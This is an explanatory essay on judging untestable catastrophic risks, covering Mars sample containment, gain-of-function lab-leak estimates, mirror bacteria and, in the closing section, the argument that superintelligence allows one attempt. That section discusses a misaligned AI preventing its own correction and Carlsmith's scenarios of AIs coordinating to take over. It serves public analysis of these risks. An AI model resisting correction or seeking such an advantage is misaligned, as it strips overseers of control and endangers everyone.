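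A sample capsule must also survive its landing. In 2004 NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried particles from the solar wind, hit the Utah desert at about 310 kilometres an hour. Its design had the deceleration sensors installed backwards, so its parachutes never opened. Engineers designed the capsule for the Mars samples to survive landing without a parachute, which removes that possible point of failure.

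Then the samples have to stay in a laboratory. If the entire permitted risk of one in a million were assigned to the laboratory and spread evenly over the century, it would be one in 100 million a year. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from operating records alone would take 300 million laboratory-years without an escape. High-containment laboratories have had escapes within a few decades. Scientists could shorten the exposure by sterilising the samples or quickly showing that they are safe, but it may not be possible to show this quickly.

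McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, describe a testing protocol that NASA and ESA commissioned. Scientists would first measure how much the returned material varies, to decide how many portions to examine. They would then compare its organic molecules with what chemistry produces without life. If something looked biological, they would try to work out whether it was ancient or recent and whether it came from Mars or Earth. The team found no practical series of tests that could rule out life, and no definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry was alive and able to reproduce.

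By the rule of three, if tests on 100 random portions found no organisms, up to 3% of the material could still contain them, even if the instruments never missed one. Testing more portions would lower that figure but use up more of the rock the mission was sent to collect.

The European Science Foundation faced the same difficulty when it considered the precautionary principle. The strictest version forbids an activity unless its supporters show that it carries no appreciable risk. Nobody can show this for Mars samples, so this version would rule out the mission. A milder version keeps an activity well below the level at which people have observed harm, but no such observations exist for Mars samples. The foundation's study group chose a rule that requires the best available technology and added the one-in-a-million limit as a backstop.

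### The meteorite argument

Large impacts on Mars throw rocks into space, and some of them eventually fall on Earth. Scientists had more than 50 Martian meteorites to study by 2012. Common estimates are that roughly half a tonne arrives each year, about 1,000 times the mass a sample mission might bring back. Some people therefore argue that any dangerous Martian organisms would have reached Earth long ago.

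As with cosmic rays, the natural event differs from the planned one. The Martian meteorites that scientists have dated spent about 700,000 to 20 million years exposed to radiation in space, whereas a spacecraft shields its cargo and makes the trip in under a year.

A few rocks must travel faster. If one in 10 million arrives as quickly as a spacecraft would, half a tonne a year includes only 0.05 grams of fresh material, and matching one mission carrying 500 grams would take 10,000 years. Over a billion years, that would still equal 100,000 such missions, so slow travel alone does not refute the argument.

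A more serious objection is that meteorites are not a representative sample of Martian material. A rock has to be strong to survive being blasted off Mars, whereas a rover can pick up loose soil, salts or soft mudstone, which may be better places for organisms to survive. We can learn little about these weaker materials from meteorites.

Earth's survival also doesn't show that past arrivals did no harm. The European Science Foundation accepts that living microbes may occasionally have crossed between the planets and affected evolution. An extinction hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no sign of its cause, and, as with colliders, only survivors could look back on it. In 2009 a National Research Council committee found no evidence of harm from meteorites in modern times but still wanted containment. That seems the right use of the argument, which gives reason to think a catastrophe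 is less likely but doesn't provide a probability that could justify going without containment.

### Apollo

NASA had tried to contain an unknown hazard once before. Before the first Moon landing in July 1969, scientists could not rule out microbes beneath the lunar surface. NASA planned to isolate the astronauts, their capsule and their rocks for three weeks, mostly in a new Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, examined how the quarantine went in a 2023 paper in *Isis*. The Deccan Herald reported on the paper.

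Some of the gaps were deliberate. Keeping the capsule sealed after re-entry might have suffocated or drowned the crew, so NASA let it vent air on the way down, and the crew opened the hatch at sea. Divers threw in isolation suits for the astronauts to wear, but the suits had seawater inside them afterwards, which suggests they leaked. Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that the rules allowed a seriously ill astronaut to leave quarantine for a hospital, which would have ended the protection when it was most needed.

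Inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in the laboratory building in December 1968, and containment failed in every lab inside it during a rehearsal the following March. The leader of the inspection suggested testing containment with the bacterium that causes Q fever, which spreads easily through the air and survives harsh conditions. Managers objected that an escape could sicken essential staff just before the launch. Their objection suggests that they doubted the building could contain lunar microbes.

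After the astronauts returned, gloves tore and a leaking vacuum line sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. By 6 August, 19 people were in quarantine, and NASA did not tell the public about most of them. On the next mission, a torn glove put 11 geologists in isolation with the crew.

NASA also exposed animals and plants to lunar dust and found no infection. By NASA's own account, the programme left out species for which it had little background information, so the tests covered only a small part of Earth's biosphere. According to Degroot's paper, as quoted by IFLScience, the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". Rummel said "we would have been toast" if the Moon had carried organisms able to reproduce in the ocean.

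Three weeks without illness was good evidence, though not proof, that the lunar samples were harmless. Because the barriers never had anything dangerous to contain, the absence of illness was no evidence that they worked, and the leaks are a better guide to how well they did.

### Mars samples in 2026

NASA's Perseverance rover has been filling tubes with Martian rock since 2021, and NASA and ESA planned to bring them to Earth. By the last estimate, this would cost about $11 billion and the samples would arrive in 2040 (David, 2026, *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). Congress ended support for the existing programme in January 2026 (Brown, 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). A new team will start in January 2027 and spend a year looking for cheaper ways to return the samples (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return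 Perseverance Samples From Mars*).

China will therefore probably be the first to return samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission should launch around 2028 and return by about 2031 with at least 500 grams of material. Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) describes a laboratory in Hefei where staff will open the sample containers, sterilise the contents and assess biological risk. An official there said China would follow COSPAR's policy. In September the mission's chief scientist expected to finalise the landing site by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026).

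Under COSPAR's rules, every sample return from Mars is "restricted", which means the samples must stay contained until scientists have sterilised them or completed a programme of tests for life and biological hazards. For asteroids and other small bodies, COSPAR uses six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the body ever had liquid water, and requires containment only if every answer is "no" or "uncertain". The one in a million figure is in the European engineering standard. COSPAR's main rules for Mars samples, as the European Science Foundation summarised them, describe what containment must achieve but don't set a probability, so a promise to follow them may not commit a mission to a specific one.

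The safety argument for Perseverance's samples may not fully apply to those from China's Tianwen-3 mission. The 2025 European review concluded that living organisms were very unlikely in the rover's tubes because the rover can't drill deep enough to reach material shielded from cosmic radiation. Tianwen-3 is due to carry a drill that reaches about two metres down. Material from that depth is better shielded, which makes it a good place to look for traces of life but also weakens the assurance that the sample contains nothing alive.

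### Too strict or too lax

People who think the rules go too far can cite the 2012 committee, which said that assuming any microbe will grow anywhere could impose unnecessary and perhaps unachievable demands on outbound missions, since most microbes have needs that few places meet. Rummel told SpaceRef that danger to Earth was no longer the chief concern with returned samples. The greater worry was that microbes from Earth would make the round trip and scientists would mistake them for Martian life. This is a reason to make outbound spacecraft cleaner, even if it makes the fear of a plague look exaggerated.

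Critics on the other side doubt that agencies have taken containment seriously enough. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS* (2023) pointed out that NASA planned to send the samples to a high-security laboratory that nobody had yet designed. A writer at Science 2.0 complained that NASA's environmental impact statement ignored the smaller particle sizes that the European study had recommended. The omission matters for the safety case, although air filters usually perform worst at around 0.1 to 0.3 micrometres and catch smaller particles better.

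In May 2026 two biologists, Moxley and Ricciardi, argued from the history of invasive species that the likelihood of a disaster is "largely unknowable", as Gizmodo reports. They also worry that Earth microbes could pick up new traits in space and come back. The 2025 European review had already moved slightly toward this view. Earlier committees had been reassured that no organism from Earth's extreme environments was known to cause disease in people. The review recommended weakening that assumption, because some such organisms could endanger people with weak immune systems. It found that Perseverance's samples pose less risk than samples from other parts of Mars, but saw no grounds for relaxing the requirements.

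Researchers disagree less about containment itself. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, strongly endorse "assured containment" of unsterilised Martian material, replying to researchers who had stressed the need for biosafety. The cost of sealing a sample is modest compared with the harm it might prevent, and engineers can check a seal even if they know nothing about any organism inside. A calculated probability of one in a million deserves less trust, because it depends on people following the procedures for years.

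Moxley and Ricciardi want a quarantine laboratory on the Moon. Andy Spry, a planetary protection specialist, prefers an isolation facility on Earth and told Scientific American that people and equipment should be able to move freely between the Earth and the Moon. A laboratory off the Earth would be very expensive and could not hold the large instruments scientists want to use. It would put a vacuum between the samples and the biosphere, which no building on Earth can do. But if people worked there, one of them might fall ill, and they would all eventually have to come home.

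## Gain-of-function research and mirror life

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it threatens nobody, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered the term so broad that it can mislead. The dispute is about a small part of the field, in which researchers make viruses that might both spread easily among people and kill many of them. Supporters say the work helps them prepare vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve.

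In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between mammals. The natural virus kills about 60% of people with known infections but rarely spreads between people. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, Fouchier told a reporter that the altered virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

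The worst outcome would be a pandemic started by an infected laboratory worker. The only full test would be to infect someone and see how far the virus spread. Researchers therefore combine records of laboratory accidents, models of epidemics, death tolls from past pandemics and tests on ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compiled 240 estimates of transmission and found that results in ferrets explained 66% of the variation between influenza subtypes in people. This comparison is a useful partial test, but it could only use viruses that had already infected people, which excludes newly altered ones.

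### Three factors multiplied

Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, wanted an independent calculation of the risk and offered a rough one to show it could be done. They multiplied together the chance that a worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection spreads out of control, and the number of people a pandemic would kill.

For the first factor they used reports from American laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens. Staff at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years:

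4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory-year

A second source reported a similar rate in different units. At one federal institute, three people became infected in 634,500 hours of work at that level, which is a risk of infection of about 1% per year for each full-time worker.

For the second factor, a computer simulation suggested that 10–20% of infections with an easily transmissible flu virus would escape control. Simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Using the wider range, the yearly chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic is between

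0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

and

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those it infected, so the deaths range from

7 billion × 24% × 1% ≈ 17 million

to

7 billion × 38% × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion

Their paper gave a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a slip for 20 million, because the paper also gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, and 2,000 is 0.01% of 20 million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, repeats the 2 million figure, while Undark gives a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion.

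Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their figures could be too high because laboratories doing this work take extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people or may kill fewer than 1% of them. They said the figures could also be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, while all four infections occurred at level 3, and because some other countries have weaker standards than the United States.

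### Fouchier's reply

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier started from the same accident reports and calculated that an infection in his ten-person laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, about 40 million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), they disputed almost every step of his calculation.

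| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Estimate falls by a factor of | His basis | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses | 4 | The reports contained none, so he used "less than one" | A clean record is compatible with a much higher rate |
| Count per person, not per laboratory | 3.4 | He has 10 staff, and an average of 34 people had access to each laboratory in the reports | Some people with access spend little time inside |
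| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinate the staff | 2.9 | Flu vaccines are about 65% effective | The accident record already includes vaccinated workers |
| Give antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Early treatment is about 80% effective | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Treated, vaccinated staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies | The factor is probably 5 to 8, even if everything works |
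| Quarantine exposed staff | 100 | They would meet one person or nobody, instead of about 100 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2 | It spread less well in ferrets than human flu viruses do | Fouchier had earlier stressed how dangerous it was |
| All steps together | 40 million | | |

The choice of accident data makes a fairly small difference. By the rule of three, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby used. They also pointed out that viruses had infected people in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan.

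Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100, which Fouchier multiplied as if they were independent. Both measures can fail for the same reason, like reactor safety systems in a common-cause failure. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated laboratory escapes in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. In simulations of this kind, part of the risk of uncontrolled spread comes from a chance of around 5–15% that nobody detects the infection. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed, so that the worker takes no drugs and does not go into quarantine. Those cases alone leave a tenth of the original chance of spread, so the two measures together reduce it about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, and Fouchier's estimate rises by a factor of about 1,000. Earlier vaccination would still help somewhat, though Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess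 was that it makes an infected person only 40% less infectious.

The precautions also protect only the people who follow them. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Staff at the receiving laboratory would have had no reason to vaccinate or quarantine anyone.

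Fouchier is right that a laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff is safer than the average one. If we accept his factor of 10 for the laboratory and a factor of 5 for reduced shedding, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range falls to between one in 500,000 and one in 40,000 per laboratory-year. That is still a guess, but it does not depend on several measures all working at once. Even a slight chance of error in Fouchier's argument would raise the risk far above his figure of once in 33 billion years. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is wrong, and the true risk is then at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's original range, the total risk is one in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times his figure.

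Fouchier also argued that nature is the greater danger, since flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3% a year. Whether that is reassuring depends on which estimate of the laboratory risk is right. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would add between 0.14 and 1.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic. The upper figure is almost half the natural rate, and the virus might be deadlier than most natural ones.

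The dispute over whether ferret results apply to people affects the benefits of the experiments as well as the risks. If the altered viruses do not spread well in people, the experiments are safer, but their results are also a worse guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby give an example in which a quarter of the viruses made in ferret experiments are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, and they still considered that reduced risk exceptionally high. But health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

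No pandemic virus is known to have escaped from a high-containment laboratory, which is consistent with either estimate. The closest historical case may be the 1977 flu epidemic, which some researchers attribute to a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories at the time had little containment and tested flu strains on people. Since 2020, people have also disagreed about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals.

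### What Gryphon Scientific would and would not quantify

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the benefits of the research and the risks from accidents, deliberate attacks on laboratories and misuse of published information, according to the company's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024).

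Gryphon's team estimated how much a change to a virus would increase the risk. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presents one case in which a modified strain is two to three times as likely as the original to escape local control and would then kill ten times as many people, so its risk is 20 to 30 times that of the original strain.

This calculation does not need the rate of laboratory infections. Write h for that rate, s for the chance that an infection spreads worldwide and d for the deaths that would follow. If people make mistakes equally often with both viruses, then

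(h × s₂ × d₂) / (h × s₁ × d₁) = (s₂ × d₂) / (s₁ × d₁)

and h, the least certain number, cancels out. The cancellation fails if staff are more careful with the modified virus, or if the virus itself makes infection more likely.

The team was much less willing to estimate the absolute risk, although NIH had asked for it. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain that human error dominates the risk. They found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, on animal bites, so they had to take most of their error rates from nuclear power and aerospace. In one of their scenarios, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail, so good data on fans would not have helped much.

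Gryphon's draft report did include an illustrative estimate of how often laboratory infections would cause a pandemic. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes the passage, which covers about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu, with no known infections over 20 years. If three infections had gone unreported in that time, those laboratories would cause a pandemic about once in 750 to 5,000 years. This assumes that about 2% of infections start a local outbreak and about 20% of those outbreaks spread worldwide, so that one infection in 250 causes a pandemic. That is at most a twelfth of the chance of spread that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, though many people have some immunity to seasonal flu.

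Klotz, a biochemist who wanted a ban on the riskiest work, objected that long intervals between accidents can make something sound safe. Using mostly Gryphon's numbers, he calculated that ten laboratories working on modified bird flu for ten years would together have about a one in 55,000 chance of causing a pandemic. If the pandemic killed 90 million people, that would be about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that many expected deaths.

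Readers of the final report took absolute figures from it anyway. Undark reported one accidental infection every three to 8.5 years in US influenza and coronavirus laboratories. With a one in 250 chance of spread, that means a pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* took from the same report a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic each year, or one every 1,000 to 50,000 years.

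For deliberate attacks, the team calculated a threshold instead of a probability. The risk would match that from accidents if someone secretly infected a member of the public with a stolen virus once every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande judged from past thefts and similar incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety. A threshold is sensible here because nobody can estimate the rate of attacks well, and a policymaker only has to judge whether that rate is more likely to be above or below it.

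The team also lacked an agreed limit on acceptable risk. Most changes it studied left a virus less dangerous than the worst natural pandemic strain, which laboratories could already work with. A hundredfold increase in a very low risk might matter less than the risk from an unmodified virus in the same laboratory. Casagrande thought much of the disagreement over gain-of-function research was about which baseline to use for comparison.

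Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who advised the government's review, called the work conscientious but told Undark that the 1,021-page report was "essentially unauditable". Casagrande partly agreed, saying the report was so long that people could take from it whatever supported their case.

### Data that could narrow the gap

No practical amount of observation could confirm Fouchier's claim of less than one infection in a million years, but a few years of complete records could test Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. The United States had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2008. At that rate, they would have nearly three infections a year in total. Five years without any would put the rate below about 0.04%, a fifth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure.

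The records would have to include infections that nobody noticed at the time. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their staff's blood for signs of past infection. Regular testing would show how often exposures go undetected, which is the number that matters most to the dispute.

Observing staff at work could supply the missing error rates, and Casagrande's team later began watching how often people spill things or leave without washing their hands. These studies cannot easily capture rare, serious failures, such as a worker ignoring an order not to travel after an exposure.

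Counting accidents is less useful without recording how many hours people worked. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved mistakes in following procedures. That suggests where to improve training but does not give an accident rate. Ritterson and Casagrande suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking. They wanted a national system that also recorded near misses, modelled on the no-fault reporting system that American aviation set up after a crash near Washington in 1974. Weeks before that crash, a pilot for another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline.

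In August, NIH (2026) proposed that institutions it funds report every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures. Existing NIH rules require reports of such exposures only in work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend the requirement to natural pathogens. NIH accepted comments until 19 October.

### American policy from 2014 to 2026

The 2014 pause ended in 2017, when NIH resumed funding under new rules. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services had to review the risks and benefits of proposed work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, which they did in private. Daniel Rozell, who studies risk analysis, told Undark that the outcome was not very different from the starting point and wondered whether the assessment had been a "fig leaf". A 2024 policy combined these rules with older ones on research that others could misuse.

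In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy. The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

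- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easily dispersed
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still be funded after a single federal board reviews it. The board will include experts in microbiology, medicine, security and ethics, and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Each year it may check up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers said the rules did not apply.

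Researchers must state in writing whether each proposal falls under the policy. If it might, they and a review committee at their institution must analyse the risks and benefits before applying, and later produce a full assessment and a safety plan. If a funded experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of banned research, they must stop the experiment at once and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise or report it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

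The rule is hard to apply because the purpose of many experiments is to find out what a change does to a virus. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for a banned outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible though highly unlikely. The policy sets no numerical limit and no baseline for comparison, so the gap that Casagrande described in 2016 remains.

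Supporters think some experiments should not take place, whatever precautions a laboratory takes. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director welcomed the first explicit prohibition on work that could endanger American lives. The board also partly meets Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 demand that people without a personal stake direct the assessment, although the researcher and the institution still do the first analysis.

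The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but said this policy is so uncertain in practice that it could be too lax or too strict.

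The suspensions already in force partly support the critics' case. Of 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A mistake in that research would be serious for the people infected but very unlikely to cause the kind of pandemic that Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind.

The policy required agencies to set up the board by 18 October 2026 and issue guidance to institutions by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists, so a delay keeps research stopped instead of letting it continue unreviewed. The ban applies only to federal money, and extending it to all privately funded research would need new legislation.

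### Mirror life

The mirror organisms in the first of the seven categories do not exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins and pieces of mirror-image DNA, but not a living mirror cell.

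In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in a *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside it. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped after studying the risks. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so they were assessing an organism that nobody could yet test, even in a laboratory.

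They began with immunology. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and many of the proteins that recognise them would not fit mirror-image molecules. To produce a strong antibody response, the body usually has to cut foreign proteins into pieces and display the pieces to other immune cells, but its enzymes cut mirror proteins poorly or not at all. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the body against much less resistance than a normal one.

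The ecological argument is similar. Viruses and grazing microbes limit natural bacteria populations, and they too depend on molecules that fit together. Viruses that attack natural bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror bacteria. If mirror bacteria could survive outdoors, they might therefore spread like an invasive species without predators. Adamala's group could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

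The evidence about mirror life came from studying its molecules and the immune defences it might evade. In some animal experiments, mirror-image proteins provoked little or no antibody response. The body also breaks mirror molecules down slowly, which is why drug developers are interested in them. People born without certain immune defences can become seriously ill from bacteria that hardly affect anyone else, and their illness is a natural analogue for infection by a microbe that evades those defences.

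None of this evidence shows what a whole mirror bacterium would do, because an injected protein does not multiply and a patient missing one defence still has others. The group's conclusion depends on the assumptions that several defences would fail together and that the bacterium would grow well enough to exploit this.

The most obvious obstacle for a mirror bacterium is food. It could not use many of the nutrients that natural bacteria live on, because those are also left- or right-handed. Adamala's group replied that some natural bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. This makes growth plausible but does not establish how fast a mirror bacterium would grow in blood or soil, where natural bacteria would compete for the same food.

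Ting Zhu, a chemist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, objected in *Nature* in 2025 to letting fears about mirror organisms hold back research on the molecules. Mirror molecules could become long-lasting drugs, and a mirror cell remains far beyond current technology. Adamala's group did not want to stop research on mirror molecules either. The harder disagreement is about intermediate steps, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce useful mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer.

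The case against making mirror bacteria does not depend on a probability of disaster, which nobody could calculate. In that respect it resembles the strict precautionary principle that would have ruled out bringing samples back from Mars. But studying a Martian rock on Earth requires bringing it here, whereas most useful mirror molecules can be made without a living mirror cell, so chemists would sacrifice little by forgoing the cell, at least for now. The same is not true of all gain-of-function research, and scientists disagree about how much public health would suffer without it.

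Containment is also a weaker protection against mirror bacteria than against Mars samples, because people who made the bacteria would presumably want to grow and use them. Adamala's group opposed creating mirror bacteria even with built-in safeguards.

Researchers can test parts of the case for banning mirror life without making a mirror organism. Immunologists can expose cells to mirror molecules, and ecologists can measure how natural bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. The stronger the immune recognition, the weaker the case for a ban would be. But the last step, from separate molecules to a living population, would remain untested.

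In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The July 2026 policy commits the US government, the largest public funder of biomedical research, not to pay for creating mirror organisms. This funding ban is a footnote to a policy written mainly about viruses. It mentions organisms but not their components, so it is unclear whether a laboratory may use federal money to build a mirror ribosome. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against research to create mirror organisms by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

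## The argument that superintelligence allows only one attempt

Superintelligent AI, like a mirror bacterium, does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it will remain impossible to test safely even after somebody builds it. According to a review in Lawfare, they fear a future system that could out-think humanity as a whole, not any current one.

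Researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably pursues the goals people intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the development of AI at the point where a misaligned system could kill everyone or resist attempts to realign it. Premise by premise, the argument is:

1. After that point, a misaligned superintelligence could prevent people from correcting it.
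2. Any AI that people can test safely comes before that point and lacks this power.
3. Having the power changes how an AI behaves, or the AI itself changes on the way to getting it.
4. So whatever makes AI safe in tests must also work after a change that nobody has tested.
5. People understand AI too poorly to make that likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present knowledge. Their conclusion depends on the claim about poor understanding, because having only one attempt is not always alarming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that someone who sips from a new bottle of water also could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. People drink it because poison is so unlikely.

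### What counts as one attempt

In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). One commenter doubted that the term "one-shot" adds anything to "extinction", since extinction is irreversible whatever causes it. The commenter also asked whether deflecting a small asteroid would count as a first attempt at deflecting a large one.

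Another commenter replied that an attempt is critical if making it is likely to prevent further attempts. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid early enough for engineers to send one mission, observe the result and send another. The engineers have a deadline, but they can fail once and try again. If each mission has an 80% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4%. With a shield close to the Earth, nobody can see how well it works until the asteroid arrives. If the shield also has an 80% chance of working, the chance that it fails is 20%, however early the builders finish it.

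This definition is good because it depends on how a failed attempt affects the next one, rather than on how bad the final disaster would be. It also handles awkward cases, such as a mission that shatters the asteroid into many dangerous pieces. That mission would be critical too, because it might leave nothing that a second mission could deflect.

Launching a superintelligence is like relying on the shield, because a misaligned one could stop people from launching a better one. If the fastest project decides the outcome for everyone, running several projects in parallel would not provide spare attempts the way running several asteroid missions would.

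Practice on small asteroids would make a later attempt less novel, but failure would be just as final. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws this distinction between "first" and "critical" attempts. An attempt is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first attempt to the extent that it differs in important ways from earlier ones. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first attempt, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule with different astronauts is hardly one.

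Kokotajlo expects several critical first attempts, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. If each of two attempts has a one-in-three chance of failure and they are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%

If three independent attempts each have a one in three risk of failure, the risk that at least one fails is about 70%. But if a single fact about AI decides whether every attempt succeeds, the risk stays at one in three however many attempts there are.

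### Whether an AI could prevent correction

Yudkowsky uses the loss of Viking 1, apparently caused by a faulty update, to show that a means of correcting errors can itself fail. A superintelligence might also deliberately interfere with the people trying to correct it.

An AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AIs could hold such an advantage.

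| Who could take over | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs that coordinate | Keep them from communicating unobserved, and rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Several AIs that seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Hard to prevent, because cutting communication does not help |
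| Several AIs that seek power over a long period without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever gets this advantage, which would make the first premise false for any one system. But the world would probably need other AIs to resist a powerful one, for example to defend against a superintelligent hacker, and those AIs might have the advantage collectively.

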